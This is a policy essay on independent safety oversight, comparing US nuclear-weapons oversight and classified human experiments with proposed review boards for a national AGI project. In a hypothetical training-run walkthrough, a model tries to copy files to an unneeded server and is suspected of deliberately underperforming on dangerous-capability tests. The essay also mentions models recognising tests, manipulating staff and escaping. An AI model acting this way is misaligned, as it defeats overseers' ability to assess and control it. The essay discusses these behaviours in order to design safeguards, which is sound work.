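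The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes how Congress divided the AEC's work. Promotion of nuclear energy went to an agency under the president, now the Energy Department. Safety standards and licences went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because Congress thought political and industry pressure had led to bad decisions on them. The 1973 oil crisis also contributed to the split, since the White House wanted an agency that would concentrate on energy research.

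The NRC had five members with fixed terms, its own technical staff and the power to close a plant. It used that power in March 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. No outside regulator could have closed a federal plant making plutonium for bombs.

### Why the weapons plants stayed outside

The 1974 act gave the NRC authority over commercial reactors and a short list of government facilities, such as demonstration power reactors and some radioactive waste stores. The weapons plants were not on the list and passed to the agency that became the Energy Department in 1977, which continued to regulate itself.

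Officials wanted this because the work was secret and an outside regulator might have interrupted warhead production. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight to maximise production, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons, but few people dispute the damage. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, remains the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere.

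The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to Hanford's N Reactor, which also used graphite to control its nuclear reaction. The Energy Department shut down the reactor for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor the weapons sites.

Secrecy did not make proper licensing impossible. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all the department's safety. The department tried NRC oversight at a few sites but dropped the idea in 1999, citing the cost. Congress also had the NRC license a plant at Savannah River, a weapons site in South Carolina, that was meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. The department cancelled the plant before it was finished.

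### A board that can look but not stop

Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment* section, the president appoints five civilian experts in nuclear safety to the safety board, with the Senate's consent. No more than three can belong to the same party. Members can't work for the Energy Department or have a significant financial relationship with it.

The board can hold hearings, investigate accidents and unsafe practices, station staff at the sites and require reports from the department. By law, the energy secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. Congress thus let the board largely decide what it needs to know, which is unusual for secret work.

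The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* section, the board sends the secretary a draft for comment at least 30 days before the final text. The secretary then normally has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation in writing, and another 90 days after accepting it to produce a plan. These steps add up to about five and a half months before anyone has to fix anything, while a frontier training run can finish in three months. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it can go to the president, who decides.

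The secretary of energy can reject the board's recommendations, and the board cannot fine anyone or shut a plant. The U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board* section describes the secretary as "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites, a combination of roles that Congress abolished for civilian reactors in 1974.

#### The tritium recommendation

One recommendation that was refused was Recommendation 2019-2, which the board issued in 2019 about the tritium facilities at Savannah River. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, and because it decays, the site has to keep replacing the supply in existing warheads. The board was worried that a major accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give people working nearby dangerous doses of radiation. It wanted quick temporary protections, followed by better permanent ones.

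The department rejected the recommendation, arguing that improvements already under way were enough. The board could not order the improvements, so in October 2023 it required a yearly report and briefing on the safety system upgrades and the remaining analysis. The department did not submit the report due on 4 April 2026. In July, seven years after raising the hazard to workers, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department had missed the deadline without explanation.

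The department responded better to other recommendations. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium and other materials were deteriorating in plants that had stopped production at the end of the Cold War. The department accepted the warning and spent years making the materials safer. The board says the department and its contractors cooperated fully for most of the board's history. An adviser can therefore do a lot of good when the sponsor is willing to listen. The disputes since 2018 are a better guide to what happens when a sponsor resists advice.

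#### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the board. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who run most of the sites. At a hearing that August, according to Insurance Journal (2018), the board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information since the change, including information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at its plutonium facility. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

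Congress sided with the board in the defence act for 2020, letting the secretary refuse someone access only if they lacked the right security clearance or did not need the access for their duties. Congress also confirmed that the board could see drafts and internal deliberations, as long as it did not publish them. GAO later concluded that the order had wrongly let the department decide what the board should see. In 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on access, which Congress had told them to negotiate.

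This was about as complete a victory as an adviser can win, but it lasted only four years. In its report for the first half of 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) listed no refusals. In March 2026, two senior Energy Department officials sent a memo to the department's site managers. They told staff not to give the board draft standards or "executive deliberative information", and to refer to headquarters, before answering, any request they thought might exceed the board's authority.

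The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reproduced the memo in a letter of 29 April and objected that the memo revived positions Congress had rejected in 2020. The officials were right that the board only advises and that the law excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from its functions. But the law's next sentence, which the memo left out, entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

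The board has been unable to carry out several reviews, including one of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas. Workers there use the testers while assembling and dismantling nuclear weapons, and a stray current could be disastrous. The board's staff asked for 33 documents from three sources. NNSA, the department's nuclear-weapons agency, met the staff twice and then, on 11 March, paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction.

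Between January and June the department explicitly refused eight requests. It stopped inviting the board's staff to a regular safety call among the weapons sites. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". At the Nevada test site, the board's staff received redacted safety reports and lost access to databases they had used for years. The board called these access problems the worst in its history. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the problems had continued into the autumn.

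The board's remedy is to list such refusals for Congress every six months, as it did in July. That month it also suspended many of its routine public reports on the sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026), so outsiders now have less information too.

#### One member out of five

Vacancies weakened the board without anyone being dismissed. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of the three needed for a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chair's term ended that October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). In November, the Arms Control Association criticized the White House for not nominating enough people. Lee was still the only member in July 2026.

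Congress is partly to blame for the board's vacancies. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) points out that the defence act for 2020 stopped members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms. This made vacancies more likely, although the same act protected the board's access.

The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that a board can no longer issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. It can still give informal advice, but the secretary has no duty to answer it. Some department officials have also given the missing quorum as a reason for ignoring the board's requests, although the law requires them to cooperate however many members the board has.

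### Secret experiments on people

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it so that they could set safe limits for workers in the bomb plants. Almost none of the patients knew they were part of this safety research.

The story became widely known only in 1993, after a newspaper in Albuquerque identified several of the patients. The next year, President Clinton appointed an advisory committee of doctors, ethicists, lawyers and historians and had agencies open their secret files to it. The committee's final report, in October 1995, described nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974. Many, but not all, were harmless tracer studies.

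The committee found that secrecy had protected officials as well as the country. A 1947 AEC memo told staff not to release documents about human experiments that might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits. In 1953 the defence secretary adopted strict rules on consent for research into atomic, biological and chemical warfare, then classified them Top Secret. Many researchers who were supposed to follow the rules never saw them.

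The committee had excellent access and plenty of expertise, and few of its members had any reason to protect the programmes. But the experiments it reviewed had ended at least twenty years earlier, so its report could lead to an apology and compensation but could not prevent the harm.

#### The 1997 memorandum

Clinton tried to fix this in March 1997 with a memorandum on classified research involving people. Ordinary federal research already needed approval from an ethics board under a regulation called the Common Rule. The memorandum added stricter conditions for secret studies:

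- Researchers could not skip informed consent. They had to tell volunteers that the study was classified and, except in some low-risk studies, which agency was behind it.
- The ethics board needed at least one member from outside the government, with the necessary security clearance.
- The board had to decide whether volunteers needed classified information to give meaningful consent.
- Any board member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the head of the agency, and from there to the White House science adviser. The adviser could decide the case or hand it to a panel of cleared people from outside government.
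- Agencies had to report each year how many secret studies they were running.

A cleared outsider sees a secret study on human subjects before it begins, and can raise an alarm without majority support. Under the Common Rule, an official can block a study that the ethics board approved but can't approve one that the board refused. On paper, this gives a small ethics board more authority over a secret experiment than the nuclear safety board has over a plutonium plant.

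The rules only partly came into force. Clinton gave the agencies a year to jointly add them to the Common Rule, and barred classified human research after that until they had. The joint rule does not appear to have been issued, and the revised Common Rule of 2017 doesn't contain the extra protections. The Energy Department and the Pentagon instead put most of them into internal rules, which each can change on its own. There is very little public evidence of how these boards behave, or whether a dissenting member has ever used the appeal.

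The other weakness is that the ethics rules apply only if someone classifies an activity as research. The 2017 revision excludes authorised operational activities for intelligence and defence, "as determined by each agency". In 2010 Physicians for Human Rights accused CIA medical staff of experimenting unlawfully on detainees by recording the effects of harsh interrogation and using the results to adjust the methods. The CIA denied that this was human research. If the CIA was right, the activity was outside the remit of any ethics board. An agency could similarly call a risky use of an AI model an operation rather than a test.

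The appeal route is also flawed because it ends with the president's science adviser, who is one of the people in charge of the Genesis Mission. In 1997, the science adviser was a fairly neutral judge of a radiation study.

### Where the comparisons break down

A reactor stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it, and it cannot be copied as an AI model can. Engineers know the main ways a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant, and can calculate how much radiation a bad accident would release. A model's developers, however, may not know what it can do until they have trained it, and each new ability adds more ways it could fail.

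The safety board's authority also depends on location. It covers "defense nuclear facilities", and NNSA now blacks out report passages about other buildings on the same site. An AI model could run in a civilian data centre while controlling equipment in a weapons laboratory, so it would be hard to decide which facility an inspector should be allowed to see.

Research on people differs from frontier AI projects because researchers can identify their subjects in advance. Each volunteer can refuse, and an injured volunteer can complain or sue. If a model escaped from a government laboratory, it could harm people who had never heard of it, and no researcher could have asked for their consent. Ethics boards also usually review one modest study at a time, which can wait a few weeks, whereas a president who believes China is about to build a more powerful model won't want to wait.

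These differences make the technical side of AI review harder, but they give little reason to expect that an AI reviewer would avoid the political troubles of the older ones. Officials weakened the safety board by leaving seats empty and disputing its jurisdiction, and neither method was specific to nuclear work.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, Congress's standard way to protect a regulator from the president was to create a board of several members whom the president could dismiss only for a good reason, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. NRC commissioners had the same protection.

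On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without giving one of the listed reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. An agency uses executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties.

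Strictly, the case decided only whether the FTC's commissioners could keep their protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now appear to be on "precarious legal footing". According to the National Law Review, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the NRC among those agencies. The Regulatory Review goes further and treats the NRC as an ordinary executive agency from now on. That view is probably right, since granting and refusing licences to private companies is close to the Court's description of executive power. Trump had dismissed one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before the ruling.

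The Court made an exception the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI board could hardly claim such a tradition when even the FTC, which is 111 years old, did not qualify.

#### Accountability in a secret programme

Roberts argued that someone has to answer to the voters, not that experts are useless. If a president controls an agency, people know whom to blame when it does badly. If the president doesn't, he wrote, the agency tends to become more obedient to Congress rather than free of politics. The AEC's history gives this argument some support. It was an independent commission, but its independence from the president did not stop it from putting reactors ahead of safety.

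The argument is much weaker for classified work, because voters can't blame a president for a dangerous training run they don't know about. The Regulatory Review suggests that insurers could make up for some of the NRC's lost independence by charging careless reactor owners more, but a government project normally has no outside insurer.

#### What kinds of board can still be independent

Under the Court's ruling, Congress can still protect members of an agency from removal if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". Congress can also set up independent bodies to help with its own work. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power, but no ordinary agency.

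The nuclear safety board might fit the exception the Court left open, because it only gives advice and does not regulate private companies. But the board investigates, and the Court's opinion calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". Congress also placed the board in the executive branch (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2023), and it mainly advises the energy secretary rather than Congress. A board that belonged to Congress, as GAO does, would have a stronger legal position.

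But Congress couldn't then give that board the power to halt a project. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that the head of GAO could not decide on binding budget cuts, because Congress can't give executive power to an official it can remove. An order to stop a federal training run would probably fail for the same reason. Congress can therefore create a reviewer that the president can't dismiss or one that can order the executive branch to stop, but probably not one that meets both conditions. The exception is a court like the one that approves secret surveillance, because the president can't dismiss its judges.

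Congress still controls the procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can require a quorum before an agency acts, or more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. The effect depends on who needs the board's vote. The nuclear safety board's empty seats do not hold up the Energy Department, because the plants can run without the board. If the law required the board's approval before a project could take a step, a president who left the seats empty would stop their own project. The president could still dismiss members who voted no and nominate more agreeable ones, but the Senate would have to confirm each of them.

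## Designs for reviewing a single national AGI project

Congress created an outside safety board for the nuclear-weapons plants in 1988, more than forty years after the first of them began operating. The United States has no single national AGI project yet, so Congress could still require a safety reviewer in the law that creates the project. Most advocates of a national project want to beat China or to take AI away from its current owners, and they have written less about safety review. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a detailed design for review in 2025.

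### From a "Manhattan Project" to nationalisation

The best-known proposal is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. It asks Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a chipmaker would have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers.

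The recommendation would make the government mainly a customer with unusual buying power, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and companies could still run the training. It does not mention safety review. A year later, the commission urged Congress to start a broad initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

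In 2026 the debate shifted to who should own the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would make certain AI companies give half their shares to a public fund under a seven-member commission. The fund would have votes and board seats, and would pay the public as its value grew. Its commissioners could vote against a dangerous training run, but halting the run might reduce the payments, so the whole electorate would have a financial stake in continuing it. President Trump has reportedly discussed smaller government stakes with the companies, though nobody had released details by July.

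The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies completely. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. That act would probably not be enough, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

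Ackerman points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and still works there. Outsiders can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to help sell shares. This is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect the companies, but a weaker one for government ownership, since the public would see even less of a model owned by a classified agency.

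In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes nationalisation in any form, including both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the industry outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that competing firms discover which ideas work, whereas officials in a state-owned industry would have to choose the winners. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

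Thierer's point about discovery applies to safety as well as products. Nobody knows which method of controlling very capable AI will work, and a single organisation could commit to the wrong one. But he also assumes that failure is survivable, as it is when a company goes bankrupt and another replaces it. If a model escapes, nobody may be able to recall it.

### Has any government adopted the idea?

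As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a single AGI project. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force, which President Trump set up in October, as a coordinating body that has no budget or statutory authority and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its name doesn't mean that it is building anything, because a September order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Its early acts included telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

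The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists the Genesis Mission as the flagship, alongside school programmes and a student competition. Genesis divides its funding among hundreds of scientific projects. A government could in principle have started an AGI project in secret, though its data centres and power supply would be hard to hide.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

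Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralised AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. She draws her answers from interviews with an unreported number of experts in AI safety and governance, and from precedents in nuclear power, aviation and intelligence. Interviews are a good way to collect possible failures and remedies, but they can't show that the remedies would survive the pressures of a real project. Specialists in AI safety are also more likely than most people to favour strong measures to slow or stop a project.

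#### Reporting what the model can do

Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability or "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, adjusted for better methods that get more out of each calculation.

The choice of factor determines how often a project must report. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, the doubling rule would produce six reports and the sixfold rule two. She wants the level that triggers a report to be well below the level that triggers a pause, so that leaders have some warning.

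For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Staff could also raise less urgent concerns through a dissent channel that must produce a decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has three people review each technical disagreement, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, and lets the dissenter appeal. In an AGI project, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes broadening the law that protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" so that it covers anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

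#### A brake that any technical worker can pull

Any member of the technical staff who feared an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run by calling a designated senior colleague. No one else would need to act. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

A pause would need more senior approval the longer it lasted. The worker might have to give the audit and risk teams a written justification within an hour. If the threat looked credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later. The board would make the final decision on whether to restart.

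Any worker on Toyota's assembly line can similarly pull a cord to stop production. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a spy or disgruntled engineer could abuse this power in an AGI project. She considers letting staff only request a pause, which a team would review quickly. This would reduce the risk of sabotage but might be too slow to stop a model that was already escaping. An unnecessary one-hour halt would do much less harm than a missed escape, so her preference for letting staff stop work directly seems right.

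The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Because the data centre would have no outside connection, the president would have to go through the same designated person.

#### The board and its four checkpoints

The board would consist of civilians with technical expertise in catastrophic AI risks. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or refuse major steps, and the same access to data centres, documents and staff as on-site contractors. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the appointment rules from the nuclear safety board, which can only advise, but would make the AI board's refusals binding.

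She contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. A panel of four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members. Many other Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan.

The project would have to present a safety case at four points in a model's life:

- before pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data;
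- after pre-training and before post-training, in which developers shape its behaviour and sharpen particular skills;
- before internal deployment, when the project's own staff start using it;
- before any expansion of its permissions, such as access to new data, more computers or the internet.

A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the board's size or the fraction required. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, a step would need four votes. If no party could hold more than three seats, as on the nuclear safety board, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree.

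#### An auditor and a team that only estimates risk

Ordinary inspectors general know little about frontier AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project. Congress created such offices for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and for the bank rescue of 2008. The new office would check that staff followed the safety rules and would try to break the project's safety methods, as a team at Anthropic does with that company's.

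A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint and forecast it several steps ahead. It would have no part in deciding whether to proceed, because people who want a particular decision may skew their estimates to support it. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, similarly distinguished estimating the risks of hazardous chemicals from deciding what to do about them. It did not recommend separate staff, for fear that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them, but have them meet weekly.

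The board would need the team's long-range forecasts as well as its estimate for the next step, because a series of individually tolerable risks could add up to one that no member would have approved at the start. For example, if the board accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of twenty votes, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

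### One training run, from plan to refusal

Suppose the project plans a model with four times the effective compute of its last one. The model doesn't exist yet at the first checkpoint, so nobody can test it. The safety case relies instead on forecasts from smaller models, the security of the data centre and the plan for stopping the run. The board approves the safety case by four votes to one.

Six weeks later, an engineer runs a routine test on the half-trained model and sees it try to copy files to a server that its task doesn't require. She calls the designated colleague, who stops the run. Within an hour she sends her written account to the auditors and the risk team. They find that the test instructions mentioned the server, so the model may have been confused. The board allows training to resume on condition that staff test the model twice as often.

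After pre-training, testers check the model for abilities that could cause damage on a very large scale, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. The model does badly, but the special inspector general's staff suspect that it is underperforming deliberately, so they briefly train a copy on similar but harmless problems. The copy scores much higher, and the board sends the safety case back.

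The developers strengthen the safeguards, finish post-training and ask to use the model in their own research. The board, which can approve some uses and refuse others, lets the model analyse experimental results but not write the code that will train its successor. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research thirty times faster, people might have to spend thirty times as many hours checking it, and she wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

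Finally, the developers ask to connect the model to the internet. Their safety case depends on tests that the model might recognise as tests. Three members vote yes and two vote no, so the request fails, and the project's director calls the White House.

### Could the board refuse a president?

Under this design, the president can stop a run but can't overrule the board's refusal. Suppose intelligence officials tell the president that China is three months from AGI. The risk team puts the chance of disaster from going online at 2%, above the board's limit of 1%, while the president believes that waiting carries a 10% chance of Chinese domination. The board has to refuse because Hastings-Woodhouse limits it, as far as possible, to technical safety. The president is comparing 2% with 10%, and so has a strong reason to look for a way around the board's refusal.

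After the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026, the president could probably dismiss members of a board with this much power. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before that ruling, when the heads of the nuclear regulators she used as models looked safer from dismissal. The president could also move the work to another agency and argue that the board had no jurisdiction there. Congress could make this harder by forbidding any agency to spend money on a large training run without the board's approval.

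A technical lock would help more than a legal one in the first few days. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes chips that start a frontier training run only after several parties have each approved it with a cryptographic key. Belfield envisions governments holding the keys, but a board could hold one. The board could then block a run without anyone having to disobey the president. Engineers would have to build the lock into the chips first, and a determined president could buy chips without it.

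The president's information might also be wrong. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that poor estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take risks. She would separate the analysts who track China from the people building the model, because the builders benefit when a rival looks close. But if the board's job excludes strategy, its members may never see those analysts' work and would have trouble challenging a president who exaggerated it.

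### Could anyone find the members?

The board needs people who understand how advanced AI could go wrong and who do not depend on the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting them from CAISI, defence testing offices and independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. CAISI and the defence offices belong to the executive branch, so their staff would have to leave to be independent of the president.

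The research groups are better placed, but the government can pressure them too. Stan reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating METR, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

Defining an expert is also difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI specialists in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas were more worried. She therefore warns against treating a strong record in machine learning as a qualification. Her warning makes sense, but whoever writes the qualifications partly determines how the board votes. A president could fill the board with distinguished researchers who had never thought much about loss of control. If Congress required familiarity with the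 subject, it would tend to get people who were already alarmed.

Centralisation would worsen the shortage of qualified reviewers. While several companies build frontier models, an engineer can leave one and examine another. If the companies merged into one project, nearly everyone with recent experience would work for the sponsor, and a board member who wanted to return to frontier research would have only one possible employer.

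### Can anyone write the safety case?

Developers can often argue that today's models are too weak to do serious harm. That argument will fail for a model that matches people at everything, so developers will instead need evidence that it won't use its abilities dangerously. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Tests are unreliable, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

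She also concedes that no complete list of intolerable risks exists, that forecasters have no established method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that experts' estimates differ enormously. She suggests that the project's own models might help with the forecasts if the board agreed, but a board that distrusted a model would have little reason to trust its estimate of the danger. She admits that technical safety and strategy overlap, since fear of a rival can unconsciously change how much risk people accept.

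A project that needs a convincing safety case to go ahead has to stop if nobody can write one. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that following her rules would delay AGI until the science improves, and says the project should prepare for that.

This position is consistent, but it makes the design hard to accept for the people most likely to start a national project. The commission wanted a programme for racing. A Congress that shared its aim might keep the board and the checkpoints but quietly lower the standard of proof, for example by accepting a case that showed only that testers had found no problem. The project would still have a vote at every stage, but the votes would offer much less protection. Congress could reduce this danger by writing the standard into law before the first training run, before anyone has a finished model to defend.

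### An allied project

An international partnership, like a board, could stop one president from deciding alone. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes one between the United States, the leading companies, and allies such as Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada. He thinks the F-35 fighter is a better model for it than CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that people often compare such plans to, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would not share it with rivals. Several allies help pay for the F-35, and those that pay more get more of the technology.

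His case rests partly on cost. If the trends he describes continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if better methods made such large runs unnecessary.

Belfield ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven qualities.

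| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Freedom from harmful racing | Allied | Private | National |
| Peacefulness | Allied | Private | National |
| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

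Belfield offers these judgments as one researcher's contribution to a debate in which the field has no consensus. His ranking on misuse seems to contradict Barnett and Scher, who rated the risk as low in a national project. They were mainly concerned with terrorists and other outsiders, whereas Belfield means misuse by whoever runs the AI, such as a government that manipulates its own voters. A national project could easily be good at preventing misuse by outsiders but bad at preventing misuse by the people who run it.

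Allied governments have a major advantage over an American board as reviewers because the US president can't dismiss their ministers. The project also needs essential chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and the most advanced chips, which Taiwan's TSMC manufactures. If each partner held one of the cryptographic keys needed to start a training run, any of them could block it.

But the allies would be sponsors too. They would have spent billions on the project and would want it to beat China, so they might not be independent of the project even if they were independent of the president. Some would also find it hard to refuse the United States. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could go their own way if it threatened to stop defending them. The partnership would still need reviewers whose own governments did not expect to gain from the next model.

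### Private developers under one rule

Governments could instead leave development to competing companies and regulate it more strictly. Belfield sketches a regime that tightens in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting. To catch undeclared runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be doing work its owner hadn't reported. A company that refused to cooperate would not be allowed to buy enough chips for a frontier model.

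In this arrangement the government reviews a project that someone else sponsors, which solves much of the independence problem because the regulator would have no model of its own to protect. The regulator would still face pressure from a White House that wanted American companies to win.

The usual objection to having several companies develop AGI is that they race each other. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to weaken its own required safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. In her view, a key advantage of a single project is that it could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without fear of losing to a domestic competitor.

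A regulator could provide most of that advantage by imposing the same threshold on every company. A firm that stopped at the threshold would then lose nothing to its American rivals, who would have to stop too. Enforcement would be harder, since inspectors would have to watch several companies instead of one. But companies can learn from each other's accidents, and their engineers have a reason to point out competitors' mistakes. Neither arrangement removes the pressure to keep ahead of China.

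### Power at home and rivals abroad

The strongest argument against a single project may be political. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In both cases, one person can make a decision that affects millions. Some members of Congress want to end the president's sole authority to order the first use of nuclear weapons. A national AGI project without a strong board would also give the president sole authority over the most capable AI.

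*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, agreed that centralising would reduce racing among Western developers but found the effect on the race with China unclear. It tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because rival developers check each other's power and a merger would remove that check. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most of this problem outside her design, although she recommends a plan in case people inside the project try to use AGI to seize power.

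A national project could also alarm other countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that understood this would have a strong motive to stop the project, by force if necessary. According to the paper, each side would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and races only because it can't trust the other to hold back.

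In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to begin with sabotage, such as cyberattacks on a training run, and to consider attacking data centres if that failed. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on their work in advising the project to prepare for threats of war. How governments would behave is uncertain, since a state might misjudge how close its rival was to AGI or decide that attacking a nuclear power was too dangerous. But one well-known national project would be an easier target than a dozen commercial data centres, and harder to pass off as ordinary business.

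If these writers are right, a pause would calm a rival only if the rival could confirm it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the United States tell China about a serious halt, share evidence of the danger if possible, and offer a treaty. A separate team at a national laboratory, perhaps Sandia, would develop ways to verify such an agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists tested methods for measuring each other's nuclear explosions while their governments were still adversaries. Verifying an AI agreement would be harder, because nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace in a data centre. The monitoring would probably have to take place while the chips were running.

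## Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments also pay for AI and use it in secret. Britain has the most experienced state testing institute, the European Union has a binding law that applies to public bodies, and Chinese regulators can keep a model off the market. All three arrangements exclude most of the government's own national security work.

### Britain: the tester and the investor

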